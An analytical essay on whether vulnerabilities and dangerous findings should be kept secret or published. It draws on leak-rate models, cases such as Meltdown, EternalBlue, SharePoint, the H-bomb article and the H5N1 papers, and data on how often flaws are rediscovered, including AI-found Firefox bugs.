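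Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin could have cured them. The third was the FBI laboratory's continued use of unsound forensic methods despite hundreds of letters from one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that assumption.

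| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million. For 30,000 holders, φ is then 11.5 percent and the chance of a leak within a year, *L*, is 10.9 percent. This result follows from what Grimes had assumed about PRISM, which was 30,000 holders and a 50 percent chance of exposure over six years. Any constant risk that adds up to 50 percent over six years comes to about 11 percent in the first year, so the result is not an independent prediction.

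Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, including janitors. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same method gives a leak rate per person a hundred times higher. Grimes had already said that the true number was probably much smaller, and that he chose large numbers to make his conspirators look as discreet as possible.

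Robbins also complains that the method may make people seem more likely to leak than they are, because all three secrets came out and secrets that people kept can't appear in the data. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, identified a mistake in how Grimes handled groups that shrink as members die. His curves for such groups rise and then fall, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes accepted the point, and in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he added up the risk over time correctly. The mistake doesn't affect groups of constant size, including the 30,000.

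In the same discussion, Robbins argued that nobody could get a general rate from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true but doesn't help much if somebody has to choose a number.

A deliberately low leak rate suited Grimes's purpose, because if even very discreet people couldn't have hidden a fake Moon landing, real people couldn't have either. But a company that used such a low rate to decide how many partners to warn about a flaw would underestimate the risk of a leak. The next table shows the chance that a secret known to 2,000 people leaks during a 90-day repair.

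| Assumed rate for each holder | Chance of a leak in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Once in 245,000 years (PRISM) | 0.2 percent |
| Once in 4,100 years (FBI laboratory) | 11 percent |
| Once in 270 years (the invented rate) | 83 percent |

At the PRISM rate, the expected exposure with 2,000 holders falls from 49 days to about two, and restriction is much better than publication. The invented rate isn't absurd, though. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about the bad tests, Grimes's method would give a rate of about one leak per person every 230 years. Whitehurst exposed problems across the whole laboratory, so more than 28 people probably knew.

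The risk of a leak grows in proportion to the number of people who know the secret only if they are alike and act independently. A hundred careful engineers may add less risk than one person like Manning or Teixeira, who copied secrets from shared networks. Grimes also counted only leaks by insiders, but outsiders can steal a secret or work it out themselves.

### Outsiders read the repair

Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. Researchers found that a malicious program could use traces of this guesswork to read data it wasn't allowed to access. Jann Horn of Google privately told the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in June 2017, according to Communications of the ACM. The flaws affected a large share of the world's computers, so the makers of processors, operating systems and cloud services had to prepare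 their patches together. They planned to make the flaws public on 9 January 2018.

The technology site The Register broke the story on 2 January, and the full details were public a day later. bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018) traces the early news to people who had analysed patches on a Linux mailing list, where developers review changes in public. The patches separated the memory of the operating system's core more strictly from that of ordinary programs. Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, quotes an observer who thought the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline."

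People outside the embargo worked out the secret mainly by inference, but one of their clues came from someone inside it. On 26 December an AMD engineer submitted a change that exempted the company's chips from the new protection. The accompanying note explained which kind of memory access the chips didn't allow, and came close to describing Meltdown.

Many engineers were still testing their patches when the news broke early, because they thought they had until 9 January, according to an interview in All About Circuits. Still, the embargo held for about seven months and ended only a week early. Willison found it remarkable that so many people and companies had kept quiet for so long. Telling fewer people might not have prevented the early end, since the Linux developers had to know and their code was public. The companies could have planned to publish as soon as the repair became visible,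 instead of on a fixed date.

### Thieves took a finished weapon

EternalBlue was an exploit that the NSA built to take over Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

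This secret got out through a theft, but nobody has publicly established how the thieves did it. They may have broken into a computer, or an insider may have handed over the files or taken them somewhere less secure. Grimes's model would cover only some of these possibilities.

The thieves didn't need to understand the flaw. Unlike Greenglass's rough sketches from Los Alamos, a copied exploit is ready to use as a weapon, and the thief can easily copy it again. An agency that must keep an exploit can reduce the risk by limiting the number of copies, which may matter more than limiting how many people know the flaw exists.

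The NSA couldn't get the exploit back, but it could help make it less useful. The Washington Post reported that the agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and two months before WannaCry. Most victims hadn't installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

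### A suspected leak among partners

Microsoft gives selected security companies early notice of flaws through its Active Protections Program, so that their products can recognise attacks when a patch comes out. The usual notice is 24 hours, and some trusted partners hear up to five days earlier, according to Cyber Security News, which cites Bloomberg. Members promise not to take part in attacks.

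In May 2025 the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft notified partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first attempts to exploit the flaws also came on 7 July. Microsoft attributed attempts to three groups based in China, two of which it called state actors, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* reports. Microsoft released the first patch on 8 July, but it didn't fully fix the problem. Attackers then broke into dozens of government agencies and companies.

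Microsoft examined whether a partner had leaked the information. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and in 2012 Microsoft had expelled one, Hangzhou DPtech, for leaking code that exploited a Windows flaw. A person or company in the programme may have done the same in 2025, but the evidence is mostly timing. The attacks began the day before the patch was released, so the attackers can't have worked out the flaws from it. But they might have found the flaws themselves, or learned about them from somebody outside the programme.

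Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that Microsoft no longer gives code that demonstrates an attack to partner companies in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China. They get a general written description instead. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* adds that the description arrives at the same time as the patch. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, dates the announcement to 20 August.

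The rule about government reporting matters even if no employee broke a promise. A company that must report what it learns shares the secret with an unknown number of officials, so Microsoft's list of members left out some of the people who knew the secret. Counting the names on that list, as Grimes's formula does, would have understated the risk.

Microsoft kept the partners but gave them less detail and less time to misuse it. As a result, honest Chinese security companies have less to test their products with and start later. The benefit depends on how hard it is to turn a description into an attack. AI models such as Mythos Preview have made this easier, so withholding code probably holds back fewer attackers now than it did in August 2025.

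### An article about the hydrogen bomb

Once information has spread, its owner may try to restrict it again. The US government tried this in 1979, when The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a former Air Force pilot with a few college science courses and no security clearance. He pieced the article together over six months from recruitment brochures, environmental reports, books, factory visits and interviews. He also had some help from a leak when a student at one of his talks passed on a hint from workers at a weapons plant.

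The government offered to rewrite the article, but the magazine refused. On 9 March, District Judge Warren temporarily barred the magazine and its staff from disclosing any restricted data in the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). He later replaced this order with an injunction.

The injunction bound the magazine, but other people could read the same sources. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published material that revealed the secret. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (2009), the Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and the Madison Press Connection printed it in September. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives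 Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine printed the article unchanged in its November issue. In *The 'secret' revealed*, the magazine's editor, Knoll (1979), wrote that trying to suppress the article had caused far more technical information to be disclosed than the article contained. He was hardly neutral, but the two letters support his claim. Anyone interested in bombs could also infer from the lawsuit that the article was worth reading.

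The injunction delayed publication by more than six months. It's hard to say whether the delay protected anyone. Five countries had already worked out the design independently, and Morland thought building a bomb would take the resources of at least a medium-sized government. A government with those resources could presumably have found the sources that he and the Argonne physicists used.

### The flu papers

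In late 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had papers ready on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both groups had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government promised a secure system for sharing those details with people who had a "legitimate need", according to official statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The system would apply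 need-to-know to scientists around the world. Both journals agreed in principle to remove the details if the government developed the system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

No such system existed, and in February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could devise one quickly, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). American and Dutch export rules were one of the obstacles. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) states that the American rules exempt research that scientists publish freely, but can apply once the scientists accept limits on who may see it. A scientist could therefore need permission to send a few foreign colleagues something she could legally have posted online.

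American policy also left few options between keeping research secret and publishing it openly. Under a presidential directive, the government could not restrict the reporting of research it had funded unless it had classified the work or a statute applied. If officials had classified the flu papers, many of the foreign health workers who needed the details could not have read them.

In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority's first reason concerned the revised data rather than any failure of the sharing system. The majority judged the data "not immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could soon use them to cause harm, and also thought the findings could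 help countries watch for dangerous strains. The board still called a secure way to share sensitive results essential.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did enable misuse in the near term, and that health agencies weren't equipped to benefit from it soon. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter, which also leaked, that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind. Both studies appeared in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

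That year, *Nature*'s editors adopted a general policy against removing key findings or sending them only to selected readers. The journal's editor, Philip Campbell, later told the National Academies that such selective sharing was infeasible in practice. He asked who would hold the data, who would decide who could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. Government agencies have procedures for handling these matters with their own secrets, but universities in different countries had no common equivalent. Several years after the dispute, the National Academies still found it unclear whether a practical mechanism for selective sharing existed.

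Nobody tried restricted sharing in the flu case, so the case is weak evidence that it can't work. It more strongly suggests that a list has to exist before someone needs it. Michael Imperiale, who served on the board, later suggested the more modest aim of temporarily slowing access to dangerous information.

### What restriction can still do

The government tried to restrict the bomb article when outsiders could already assemble its contents from public sources. The flu results had reached laboratories, journal staff and advisers but, as far as anyone knew, had not reached anyone who wanted to misuse them. What restriction can do depends on whether only a few people know the secret, many people know it but no attackers do, or attackers know it.

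When only a few people hold a secret, restriction can still prevent it from spreading. The holders can keep the list short, guard every copy of an exploit and avoid leaving clues in public repair work. They can also finish the repair sooner. In Grimes's formula, halving the time reduces the risk about as much as halving the number of holders, without excluding anyone who could help.

After many people have learned a secret, its owner can still control what they learn next. Microsoft did this when it stopped sending exploit code to some partners. The NSABB did something similar when it approved Fouchier's results but advised him to leave out further details that would make misuse easier. The owner can also have a tested patch and a public warning ready before the planned date, in case the secret leaks early.

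Owners often don't know whether attackers also know the flaw. In the earlier example with 20 holders, the expected exposure under restriction was three days if attackers didn't know the flaw at the start and 90 days if they did, compared with 30 days under publication. Restriction is better only if the chance that attackers already know is below about 31 percent. If each day of publication does twice as much harm as a day of private use, that threshold rises to about 66 percent. A suspicious coincidence like the one on 7 July could reasonably raise an owner's estimate above 31 percent, even without proof of a leak.

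Restricting a secret can't take it away from attackers who already have it, and may keep defenders from learning that they are in danger. It can still delay other attackers, particularly those who need a finished tool. For a month after Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, skilled attackers could have studied the patch and built their own exploit, but WannaCry came only after the Shadow Brokers had published a working one. This is a single case, and some attackers may have used the flaw unnoticed in the meantime, but it suggests that users had some time to install the patch because the tool wasn't yet public.

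That kind of delay is compatible with a public warning. In March, Microsoft told Windows users which update to install without publishing an exploit. How long the delay lasts depends on what an attacker still needs after learning the secret. A reader of Morland's article would have needed a government's resources to build a bomb, but WannaCry's makers could download EternalBlue for free.

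## How soon others find the same weakness

WannaCry's makers relied on someone else's leak, but outsiders can sometimes work out a secret themselves. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in Livermore, California, paid three physicists to try.

In May 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn to design an atomic bomb from public information, and Robert Selden joined them the following March. All three had received doctorates in 1964 in fields that had little to do with bombs. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable people could produce a credible design without access to secrets (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). The "Nth country" was any small nation that might want its own bomb. Selden recalled that he learned all the nuclear physics he could before his job interview and found it strange that the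 interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

The physicists could use any unclassified publication. They could also ask for calculations and experiments, which laboratory staff carried out or simulated, as a small nation's technicians might have done. All these exchanges were in writing, so that nobody's expression could give anything away. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the staff normally answered only the question asked. They compared themselves to the New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the driver is heading the wrong way.

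The physicists completed a first design by December 1965 and a final one about a year later. The project took three person-years of work, and Dobson and his colleagues attributed almost half of that to writing reports. The physicists could probably have finished sooner. They chose the harder of two known methods, partly because it was more interesting, and the laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

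On 10 April 1967 the laboratory gave the physicists the results of a hypothetical test and considered the experiment a success. The physicists had used only public sources, but American law still made their design secret. Someone later asked them what they would now tell their spies to steal, but their answer was removed from the declassified report.

The result is strong evidence that secrecy alone couldn't keep the basic design of a bomb from a determined country. It is much weaker evidence of how soon such a country would have a bomb. The physicists didn't have to produce any plutonium, and under the rules they assumed that any material could be made into any shape. The reviewers, who had better computer programs, disagreed with some of their numbers and thought they were too confident about the size of the explosion. Much of that review is still secret, so outsiders can't judge how good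 the design was. The physicists also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and they kept a list of possible hints, including a colleague's remark about thermonuclear weapons that Dobson cut short by walking away.

Later bomb designers had one advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew a bomb could work. Someone who hears that a popular program has a serious flaw has a similar advantage, because they know there is a flaw to find.

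### A private stock of exploits

A single experiment can't show how often people rediscover secrets. For software, two research teams tried to measure this in 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the American think tank RAND, draws on rare access to a private collection of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The collection came from a group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public.

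Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the average exploit lasted 6.9 years and that the chance of someone else finding the flaw in the first 90 days was below 1 percent. CyberScoop reported that others had found about 5.7 percent of a given stock of flaws after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. If exploits were lost only to outside discovery, at 5.7 percent a year, they would last about 17 years on average. The measured average of 6.9 years is much shorter, probably in part because a routine upgrade can remove a flaw that no outsider has noticed.

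Lifespans also varied widely around the average. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and about a quarter lasted a decade or more. The researchers found no pattern that would let an owner predict how long an exploit would last. Flaws didn't disappear sooner if they were severe or if the program was more widely available. In a later report, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million, and attributed the wide range to uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are.

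The security writer Hanno Böck considered the study's data so weak that the conclusions were almost meaningless. That seems too harsh, since hardly anyone outside the trade has seen 207 real exploits, but they all came from one source. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk about the study, Ablon herself warned that the results apply only to similar collections and said that comparing several private collections would be better. A rival spy agency that finds a flaw won't announce it, so a comparison with public records can't detect the kind of rediscovery that governments probably fear most.

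### Flaws that several people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records of reported bugs. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. For all software except OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use, they included only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Program | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
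|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8 percent |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9 percent |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0 percent |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5 percent |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7 percent |

People still quote higher figures from the first version of the paper. In July 2017 Naked Security reported that this version covered more than 4,300 flaws and gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent within a year. The researchers published a correction in October. Some apparent duplicates in Chrome had come from Google's automated testing system, which had reported the same bug more than once, and others from one person reporting a bug twice. The researchers also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each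 year.

The corrected rates are probably still too low. Few people bother to report a flaw after a patch comes out, so later rediscoveries mostly go uncounted, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. Companies also keep poor records. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so this well-known rediscovery isn't one of the two in the table.

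Some of the finders, though, may not have been fully independent. Herr and his colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work would have guessed that the scanner contained more flaws.

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, only 10 of the 195 took more than six months. The first weeks therefore look the most dangerous, but patches end the count early for many flaws, so the data can't show how many people would have found an unpatched flaw in its second year.

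### Which rate applies

Over roughly 90 days, the rate of rediscovery was under 1 percent for the private exploits, 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the two teams measured different kinds of flaw.

A group that builds exploits wants flaws it can exploit reliably, and presumably prefers ones that others will have trouble finding. A public bug list contains whatever people happen to find, so easily found flaws are more likely to appear on it, and people are also more likely to find those flaws again. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues figures that suggest severity matters too. Its clients received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most serious flaws, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent in the next two grades.

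The products differed as well. About 60 percent of the private exploits worked against software with secret source code, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and his colleagues studied programs whose code anyone can read, and most of the makers paid people to search it for weaknesses. The team found almost no duplicates in Chrome in 2009, soon after its release, when few outsiders were looking.

The holder of a secret flaw should therefore estimate the risk from the group it most resembles. A researcher who finds an Android flaw with a common tool should assume about a one-in-five chance that somebody else will report it during a three-month embargo. An agency with an obscure flaw that took a specialist months to find can more reasonably use the RAND figure of 5.7 percent a year. Even at that rate, if the agency held 100 such flaws, others would find five or six of them in a year, and the agency wouldn't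 know in advance which ones.

Lawfare concluded that prompt disclosure brings fairly small benefits if the RAND figures match the agencies' own experience. Trey Herr drew the opposite lesson from his team's original, higher figures, and told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively. His team later conceded that nobody outside government knows how secret stocks compare with public bug lists. Their only direct evidence was the Shadow Brokers leak. Of five serious flaws in it, one (20 percent of a very small sample) had already been found by someone else and patched by the software's maker.

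The disagreement between these estimates matters less for a short embargo than for one that lasts years. In the earlier calculation of exposure, with 20 holders, publication was better only if attackers rediscovered a flaw more often than about once every three and a half months. The Android figure implies rediscovery about once every 13 months, and RAND's about once every 17 years. Both support a short embargo among a few people, provided attackers are no better at finding flaws than the people who report them.

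### 271 flaws in one browser update

RAND's data ends in 2016 and the other study's in 2017, before AI models were used to find large numbers of flaws, so neither rate is safe to use for a decision today.

In early 2026 Mozilla began searching the code of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's models. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. That one search found about a quarter as many flaws as the 1,119, of all severities, that Herr and his colleagues started from for Firefox for 2012 to 2016. The two counts don't cover quite the same things, and some of the 271 were weaknesses in backup defences that an attacker would have to combine with other flaws.

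Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If so, the flaws had stayed hidden because experts' time was scarce. A spy agency secretly using one of these flaws would have lost the use of it when users installed Firefox 150, even if nobody had leaked it.

The quality of the reports also changed quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were known mainly as "unwanted slop", because anyone could produce a plausible false report in seconds and a maintainer had to spend time checking it.

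But the count of 271 flaws doesn't show how many of them another searcher had already found or would have found. The same-day duplicate reports in Linux are more direct evidence of rediscovery, but they don't give a rate to compare with 5.7 or 12.7 percent.

Anthropic's restrictions on who could use Mythos Preview may have slowed rediscovery for a time. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. Anyone who keeps a flaw secret because only one company's model can find it is making a version of the "nobody but us" argument, and has to expect other companies to catch up.

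### Shorter lives or fewer flaws

AI may shorten how long a flaw stays secret, partly because it makes searching easier, so more groups can do it. If ten groups each have a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 40 percent. With 100 such groups, it is more than 99 percent. AI also lets each group search more code.

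The groups won't really be independent, though, because many of them will use the same few models. If one copy of a model finds a flaw, other copies probably can too. This strengthens Simon's objection to Rescorla, and suggests that someone who finds a flaw with a popular model should expect others to find it soon. But if no current model can find a flaw, 100 groups running those models add little danger, so AI doesn't equally shorten the time that every flaw stays secret.

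The main reply is that easy flaws will run out. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can finally find them all. Once Mozilla has fixed 271 flaws, attackers with the same model can't use them against anyone who has installed the update. The remaining flaws should be harder to find, and two people are less likely to find the same one. Herr and his colleagues describe a simulation by the bug bounty company HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT, which gave a rediscovery rate of 9 percent for immature software and less than 1 percent for mature software. The team that built the simulation had not published its methods.

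The history of Firefox in 2026 suggests that "easy" flaws run out only for a given level of skill. Mozilla had already searched with one model and fixed 22 bugs when a better model found 12 times as many, though part of the increase may have come from a wider search or better supporting software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use will always contain more undiscovered flaws. Programmers also keep adding new code, with new mistakes in it.

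The two arguments are more compatible than they look. Suppose that every month programmers add ten easy flaws to a program, and defenders find and fix 5 percent of the existing ones. The number of flaws settles at around 200, and each lasts about 20 months. If AI lets defenders find and fix half of them every month, the number settles at around 20, and each lasts about two months. Users then face far fewer flaws, and anyone trying to keep one secret has far less time before it is found. The supply shrinks because flaws are fixed sooner, but it never reaches zero while programmers keep making mistakes.

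This good result depends on makers fixing the flaws that AI finds. If AI finds half the flaws each month but makers can fix only a few of them, attackers will find many of the same flaws while they can still exploit them. Anthropic's backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests this is a real danger. Firefox probably shows what AI can do for defenders under good conditions, because Mozilla has paid engineers and had early access to the model.

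### Data that would settle it

To measure how often separate searchers find the same flaws, two teams could search the same version of a program with different models, without seeing each other's results or any patches. Suppose one finds 271 flaws and the other 200. If they have 50 in common, the second team has found 18 percent of the first team's flaws. Biologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and the same method gives an estimated total of 271 × 200 / 50, or about 1,080 flaws, most of them still undiscovered. If the teams have 150 in common, the overlap is 55 percent and the estimated total is only about 360. Flaws would not stay secret for long in that case, but defenders could also hope to find them all.

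The estimate assumes both searches are random. Two similar models would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the supply of flaws look smaller than it is. The experiment should therefore include human experts and older tools, and the teams should repeat it with later models. If a better model finds few new flaws in old code, the supply is running out.

Maintainers could help by recording every confirmed duplicate, with its date and the tool that found it, including reports that arrive after a patch. Anthropic's ledger of hashed findings could also help, because when the company reveals a finding, outsiders can check whether anyone else reported the same flaw after Anthropic did. The ledger covers far more flaws than RAND's collection, though its dates still need checking.

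None of this would reveal which flaws attackers find and keep secret. Investigators would have to take zero-days that criminals and spies had used in real attacks and count how many a defender had already found by the time of the attack. Agencies could also run current AI models on programs in which they hold secret flaws and count how many of those flaws the models find. That would update RAND's 5.7 percent estimate for the flaws in dispute, but an agency that got an alarming result would have little reason to publish it.

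## Whether secrecy speeds or delays repair

Rediscovery does little harm once everyone has repaired the flaw. The earlier exposure calculation assumed that a repair takes 90 days if the flaw is kept secret and 30 days if it is made public, because customers who know about the flaw press the maker to fix it. Both numbers were invented, and the choice between restriction and publication depends heavily on them.

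### Two and a half times as likely

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how publishing a flaw affects how soon its maker releases a patch. They took records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. In this study, the release of a patch takes the place of a patient's death. The method estimates how much publication changes an unpatched flaw's chance of getting a patch on any given day.

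They found that publication made the chance of a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times as high. If that chance is otherwise the same every day, a patch that would take 90 days on average in secret would take 36 days in public. The invented figure of 30 days was slightly too favourable to publication.

Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, though. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post reanalysing the team's data for 2001 to 2003, shows that makers took longer to patch publicly known flaws. The post suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that makers fix dangerous flaws first. A simple comparison would therefore make publication look worse than it is.

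The post adjusts for severity, year and type of maker, and concludes that makers take 35 percent longer to patch flaws reported privately, or 63 percent in a revised version. But this seems backwards, because in this kind of model a positive number means that patches arrive sooner, and the post's average for private reports is positive. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times. This result isn't enough to overturn the finding by Arora and his colleagues, but it shows how much the answer depends on adjusting for which flaws people publish.

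How much publication speeds up repair can decide which policy is better. In the earlier example with 2,000 holders, restriction led to 49 days of expected exposure, so publication was better only if it brought the repair time below 49 days. Making the repair two and a half times as fast does that. If secret repairs took only 35 percent longer than public ones, the public repair would take 67 days and restriction would be better.

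Patch dates also don't show whether anyone installed the patch. The best evidence on users is indirect. In their LSE blog post on security alerts, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra report that attacks ended earlier after full disclosure. They infer that defenders had acted sooner, because attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. Their inference is plausible, but they didn't observe the defenders.

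### A few victims for ten months, or many at once

People who oppose publication point to the attacks that follow it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied these attacks with data from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's anti-virus software. Symantec recorded the programs its customers downloaded, whether harmful or not. When the company later identified a file as an attack on a particular flaw, the researchers could check whether anyone had downloaded the file before the flaw became public.

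"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. These durations are probably underestimates, because the records began only in February 2008.

Most of the attacks had few targets. Attacks using each of fifteen flaws reached 102 or fewer of the 11 million computers, and for four of those flaws they reached only one. Attacks using the other three flaws reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

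Supporters of publication can use this study to argue that secrecy left victims defenceless for ten months, with no patch and anti-virus software that didn't recognise the attack. It also lets supporters of restriction argue that most of these flaws threatened only a handful of computers until publication exposed everyone else.

Part of the increase in attacks after disclosure may come from a change in what Bilge and Dumitras counted. For the period before disclosure, they counted downloads of the harmful files. For the period after, they counted the times anti-virus software detected those files, and the software presumably blocked many of these later attacks. Attackers also knew all 18 flaws already, so the study can't show what would have happened if a well-meaning researcher had found them first.

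If an attacker already knows a flaw, repairing it in secret leaves 90 days of exposure, while repairing it publicly leaves 36. Secrecy then does less harm if a day of public exposure is more than two and a half times as harmful as a day of private use. Most of the range that Bilge and Dumitras report for the increase in attacks after publication is far above that. But they counted attacks, not damage, and a spy who steals one ministry's files may do more harm than thousands of viruses that get caught.

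Attackers may also hurry when they expect a secret flaw to become public. Before the 2011 theft from the security company RSA, attackers sent the exploit file to 15 organisations during the last two weeks that the flaw was secret, apparently to use it while it still worked. Bilge and Dumitras add that some buyers pay for an exploit in instalments, which stop when the software's maker releases a patch.

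### The patch gives the flaw away

*How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, in the Hindustan Times, compares working out a flaw from its fix to a game of spot the difference. Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an n-day, and it remains exploitable on every machine without the fix. N-days are easier for AI models than zero-days because there is much less code to read.

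Attackers often used to take a month or longer to exploit a flaw, as they did in 16 of 25 cases that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 75,807 catalogued flaws, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The mean time until someone published that code was 91 days, but a minority of very late exploits raised it, and the median was 2 days.

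The most quoted recent figure, the average time to exploit a flaw, is easy to misunderstand. Google's researchers put it at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. The average is negative because many attacks begin before there is a patch. If attackers exploited one flaw 20 days before its patch and another 6 days after, the average would be −7, even though they took almost a week to read the second patch and use it.

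The figure therefore shows that zero-day attacks are common, not how fast attackers can read a patch. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports it as "under seven days", which hides the difference between the two. AI probably doesn't explain much of the fall, since Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

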